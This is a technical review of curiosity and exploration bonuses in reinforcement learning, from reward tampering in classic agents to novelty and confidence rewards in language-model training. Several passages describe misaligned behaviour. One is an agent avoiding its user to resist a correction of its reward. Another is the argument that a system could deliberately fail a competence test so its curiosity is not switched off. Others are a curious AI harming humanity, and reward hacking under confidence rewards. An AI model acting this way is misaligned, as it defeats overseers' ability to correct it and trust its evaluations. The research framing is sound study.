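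*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar choice for agents that judge the future by their present reward function. Some of these agents foresee that a later change in reward will alter their behaviour, while others plan as though they will always keep their current goal. In one example, an agent starts with a faulty reward for collecting rocks, and visiting its user corrects this to a reward for diamonds. An agent that foresees the change avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that doesn't foresee it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

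Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of Sarsa may naturally have this foresight, while off-policy learners such as Q-learning may lack it. They think the better choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. For a curiosity bonus, the designers usually intend the weight to change, which favors the agent without foresight. But that agent does not prepare for the change, so it may put effort into a plan that the next policy will abandon, as the agents with inconsistent preferences did in the previous section.

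### Whether a capable agent needs a curiosity reward

All these difficulties would disappear if an agent could explore well without a reward for it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*, thinks a learning algorithm may need a built-in curiosity drive to develop into a powerful artificial general intelligence. He also thinks such a drive is very dangerous, because the system might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about much more. His extreme example is a system so curious about the digits of π that it wipes out humanity to make room for supercomputers that calculate them.

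The opposing argument is that an agent can get the benefits of curiosity without valuing novelty for its own sake. People notice and investigate surprises partly because they enjoy it. A machine could do the same because it has worked out that better knowledge will help it reach its goals, and stop when more knowledge would no longer help. The optimal policy in Lidayan and colleagues' Bayes-adaptive framework explores this way without any bonus.

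Other sources of experience can take the place of curiosity. A large group of agents can explore without any one of them being curious if each commits to a different guess about the world and they pool the results. Human data can also help. Salimans and Chen trained an agent from one demonstration, without a curiosity bonus, and it scored far higher in *Montezuma's Revenge* than Burda and colleagues' agents, which had a curiosity bonus.

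The strongest reply is that a curiosity reward gives an agent something to learn from before it knows enough to see that information is useful and plan to gather it. The experiments partly support this. Burda and colleagues' agents did much worse in the same game without the bonus, and Sandbrink and colleagues' agents learned when to explore without a bonus only by training on a huge number of similar slot-machine tasks. So a curiosity reward is useful for some learners that start from nothing, though the demonstration result shows that it isn't the only way to get past a hard start. Both sides are predicting what a far more capable agent would need, and results from video games and slot machines are only indirect evidence about that.

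Byrnes expects that designers could probably switch the curiosity drive off once the system was intelligent enough, and that this would eventually improve its abilities, but he warns that they might wait too long. The ten-step example also suggests that if designers switch curiosity off when the system passes a competence test, a system that values its future discoveries and can foresee the switch has a reason to do badly on the test. Switching curiosity off at a preset time would remove that reason, but the designers would have to know in advance how long the system needs to be curious.

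## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text and can solve some of the problems it will practice on. An exploration bonus is therefore meant to keep it trying unfamiliar solutions.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes an answer to a question, such as a competition math problem, and a program checks the final result. The task reward r_E is 1 for a correct answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. The model is the policy, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), but the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer.

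A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the advantage

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward)/(the group's standard deviation).

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.62 and each wrong one has about −0.54. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

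### How training narrows a model's answers

A standard measure of variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is correct. A model that always solves the same half of the questions and always fails on the rest scores 50 per cent on both pass@1 and pass@32. A model that solves each question 30 per cent of the time scores 30 per cent on pass@1 but almost 100 per cent on pass@32.

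*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared models in training with the original models, giving both the same number of attempts at the training questions. The models in training solved new questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer. They also gave fewer distinct answers to the questions they had not yet solved. Those questions produce no updates, so the loss of variety must have spread from the solved ones.

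### A bonus for rare final answers

Song and colleagues found that the original models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per math question on average, which is few enough to count, although the solutions leading to those answers can vary endlessly. Their simplest bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given the same final answer to the question. They add it to the advantage with a weight λ of 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model.

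The count bonus helped models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their test scores. Such a bonus makes sense when repeated visits reduce uncertainty, but a single check shows that an answer is wrong. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers hurt performance on new questions.

The second version of the bonus subtracts a constant, giving 1/√N − 0.5. The first use of an answer earns 0.5, the fourth earns nothing and the sixteenth receives a penalty of 0.25. When every answer in a group is correct, the bonus is set to zero, because it would otherwise punish the model for repeating a correct answer. On an easier set of questions the constant was 1, so the bonus could penalize repetition but never reward a new answer. A third version penalizes an answer for matching others in the same group, regardless of how often the answer was used before.

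These are test scores at the end of training on 3,840 questions of medium difficulty, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Bonus | Llama 8B, pass@1 | Llama 8B, pass@32 | Qwen 7B, pass@1 | Qwen 7B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Count | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Count minus a constant | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Penalty for matching answers | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

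Part of the bonus's benefit came from preventing a late decline in performance. The Llama model trained without a bonus peaked at a pass@32 of 47.4 during training, higher than the 44.8 reached with the count minus a constant.

### A capped bonus for surprising answers

Counting whole solutions instead of final answers works less well. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried sorting solutions into cells by their content, but most fell into the same cell or neighboring ones. They turned to the model's own uncertainty. Their bonus B is the average of −log p over an answer's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token it chose. The total reward is

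r_E + λ_t·min(|r_E|/κ, α·B),

where α scales the bonus and κ limits it to a fraction of the task reward.

Suppose λ_t = 1, α = 1 and κ = 2, and that before the bonus a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. A typical token probability of 0.8 gives B ≈ 0.22, and one of 0.5 gives B ≈ 0.69, which the cap cuts to 0.5. With the bonus, a correct answer earns 1.22 if the model was confident and 1.5 if it was not. A wrong answer earns −0.78 if the model was confident and −0.5 if it was not. Correct answers always earn more than wrong ones, and confident mistakes earn the least. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1 before the bonus, the cap would remove their bonus.

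The bonus raised the average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four math tests from 48.2 with GRPO alone to 50.6. The gain depended on how the weight λ_t changed during training. A constant weight gave 48.2, the same as GRPO alone, while a linear decline gave 48.7 and a cosine-shaped one 49.7. The best schedule kept the weight high early and then dropped it abruptly.

Dai and colleagues also found that the bonus kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, this difference was present at first but disappeared during training.

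The evidence for this kind of bonus is mixed. Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026), in *SuS*, tried a similar bonus on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found no gain. Their own bonus, which rewards changes of strategy in correct answers, raised pass@1 from 12.1 to 14.2 per cent. But they tested on only 200 problems, so the gain amounts to about four. They also describe both parts of their bonus as necessary, but their listed settings include a weight of zero for one of them.

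### Whether wrong answers should earn a bonus

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives an RND bonus only to wrong answers, to direct exploration towards questions the model can't yet solve. It adds the bonus after computing the advantages, because adding it earlier can penalize a correct answer. Suppose a familiar correct answer has a total reward of 1.1, a novel correct one 1.9 and a wrong one 0.5. The mean is about 1.17, so the familiar correct answer has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

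Adding the bonus afterwards prevents this, but a large bonus can still cause the opposite error, in which training encourages a wrong answer. From task reward alone, the wrong answer in this group has an advantage of about −1.15, which a bonus of 1.5 would raise to about 0.35.

In five runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy from 80.8 to 82.5 per cent on grade-school math and from 67.1 to 71.3 per cent on an arithmetic puzzle. The gain on grade-school math is not much larger than the spread between runs.

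Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, do the opposite and give their RND bonus only to correct answers. When they gave it to all answers, training became unstable because the model could earn reward by producing what they call "novel garbage". Under their rule, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one whatever the value of λ. But the bonus doesn't help with a question until the model has solved it once. The two groups used different models and tasks, so their results don't show which rule is better.

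### Separating the explorer from the final model

Punjwani and Goldblum found that adding the bonus directly to the reward lowered math scores slightly, even when the bonus was limited to correct answers. It also pushed scores on tests of general abilities below those of the original model. They argue that a math reward covers only a small part of a language model's knowledge, so it can neither reveal nor repair damage to the rest.

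Their remedy, ExpDis, resembles Schäfer and colleagues' use of separate policies. An explorer trained with the bonus produces solutions, and a filter keeps the shortest acceptable correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in total. A second model, the student, learns to imitate these solutions and then trains on task reward alone. The cycle can repeat, with each new explorer starting from the latest student and λ falling from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

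These are average pass@1 scores on five math tests. DAPO is the variant of GRPO that they used for comparison, and the methods had the same budget of reinforcement learning updates:

| Model | Original | DAPO | DAPO with bonus | ExpDis, one round | ExpDis, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 43.4 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 48.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 61.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
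| Ministral, 3B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 32.2 | 34.8 |

ExpDis also beat DAPO trained for four times as long. Both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning mattered. Without either one, the smallest model scored slightly below DAPO on one of the tests, AIME 2024.

A larger λ made the explorer's answers more varied but didn't always help the student. As λ rose from 0.25 to 2, the average number of different final answers per problem rose from 11.6 to 23.6 for the explorer but fell from 9.6 to 7.9 for the student.

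The score tables don't include an explorer without a bonus, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from novelty and how much from filtering and retraining. The student's learning rate was also one fifth of the DAPO baseline's, which may have helped it keep its general knowledge.

### Curiosity in larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used models with up to 235 billion, on a different kind of task. The model trains on a single open problem, such as packing circles into a square, and is judged by the best solution it finds.

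The bonus, as in ICM, is a prediction error, here that of a small network that predicts how the language model's internal state will change after each token. It applies only where the model generated a token other than its most likely one. Feng and colleagues rescale the errors in each round of training, so the bonus doesn't fade by itself, and they lower its weight, λ, over time to a fixed minimum.

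Averaged over three runs, CURIO beat the same training without curiosity on five of six math problems and tied on the sixth. Many gains were tiny, but on a problem about Hadamard matrices the largest model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. Feng and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, and for most tasks they chose λ by testing values on that same task. The largest starting weight they tried, 0.8, did worse than no curiosity on some tasks.

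They also acknowledge that a large prediction error doesn't prove a solution is new. Unlike ICM, their method has no inverse model, so nothing in its training objective prevents the network from mapping every state to the same features, which would be trivial to predict.

### When different rewards give the same advantage

GRPO's normalization causes a scale problem when the reward is a sum. Suppose a group has two answers, a correct answer earns 1, a novel answer earns a bonus of 1, and λ is 0.1. The table shows the advantage of the answer with the higher total reward. The other answer's advantage is the negative of that number.

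| Higher total | Lower total | Sum first, then normalize | Normalize first, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | Wrong, familiar | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Correct, novel | Wrong, familiar | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Correct, familiar | Wrong, novel | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Wrong, novel | Wrong, familiar | 0.71 | 0.07 |

The usual method treats all four cases the same. In the last row, novelty counts as much as correctness does in the first, although λ is only 0.1. λ also cancels out in a group of any size if all the answers earn the same task reward, because the bonus is then the only source of differences and λ multiplies both those differences and the standard deviation.

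The last column follows GDPO, the remedy proposed by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026). It normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results. It then normalizes the sums across the whole batch of questions to keep the advantages at a steady size.

GDPO can't always distinguish answers that earn different rewards. Suppose two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The normalized rewards are then opposites, so they cancel if the weights are equal. Liu and colleagues write that this case gives non-zero advantages, but that requires unequal weights. Separate normalization also keeps a bonus from fading, so λ has to fall on its own schedule.

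Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. None of the rewards was for exploring. In one test, models earned one reward for a correct math answer and another for keeping it under 4,000 tokens. After training with GRPO, the smallest model scored 23.1 per cent on AIME and exceeded the limit in 10.8 per cent of its answers. With GDPO, it scored 29.4 per cent and exceeded the limit in 6.5 per cent. Before this training, it had scored 29.8 per cent but exceeded the limit in 91.5 per cent.

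Normalizing each reward separately did not stop the easier one from dominating. Models first learned to write short answers, and their accuracy dropped early in training. Reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, though more of its answers were too long.

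Other researchers use similar methods. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, uses GDPO because otherwise a reward that varies a lot can dominate the sum. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) normalizes two exploration bonuses separately and adds each with a weight of 0.1.

### Longer and stranger answers

A language model can often earn a novelty bonus without finding a new idea. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that incoherent text can raise some novelty scores. Punjwani and Goldblum found that a bonus can make wording more varied while math scores fall. In their experiments, the reasoning of models trained to explore also tended to support their final answers less well.

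Length can also bias a bonus. Gao and colleagues first considered rewarding every partial answer, but fewer answers reach greater lengths, so longer texts look novel just because they are rarer. They switched to one bonus per complete answer, but their models still wrote longer answers than models without the bonus. They interpret this as more complex reasoning, though the increase in length alone doesn't show that.

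Entropy bonuses, which reward random token choices, are especially risky in long answers. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of being nonsense, a 100-token answer contains nonsense about 10 per cent of the time, and a 5,000-token answer more than 99 per cent of the time. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that the bonus's weight is therefore hard to choose, and shows that an entropy bonus can push a model towards choosing all tokens with equal probability. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes measuring entropy only over correct solutions, because ordinary entropy can be high whether a model has many good strategies or makes many different mistakes.

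### Rewarding the model's own confidence

Some researchers have rewarded models for being confident, which is the opposite of an exploration bonus. This intrinsic reward replaces the task reward, so training doesn't require known correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reported that it made models better at reasoning.

A related method, which rewards whichever answer the model gives most often, shows why such training can help at first. If the model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, the reward pushes this towards 100 per cent. But if it gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the reward pushes the frequency of the correct answer towards zero.

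*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that the gains don't last. Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer at first worked as well as rewarding correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. This happened with every setting the researchers tried. Other confidence rewards failed differently, with some models giving ever shorter answers and others repeating themselves.

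Simple changes to training don't prevent the collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), sampling more answers per question didn't improve models' final performance, and a penalty for moving away from the original model only slowed the decline. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) notes that averaging confidence over a whole answer can hide uncertain steps, so a wrong answer may receive a higher reward than a correct one. Its method compares confidence across several answers and uses the result selectively, and the paper reports better scores than with earlier confidence rewards.

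*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation for the collapse. If a model trains on 1,000 problems, a change that helps with only one gets support from that problem alone, while a general preference, such as for a certain number, can get support from all 1,000. The general preference therefore grows much faster, and in extreme cases the model gives the same answer to every problem. This fits an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Blocking such shared changes eliminated the collapse, and allowing them again brought it back.
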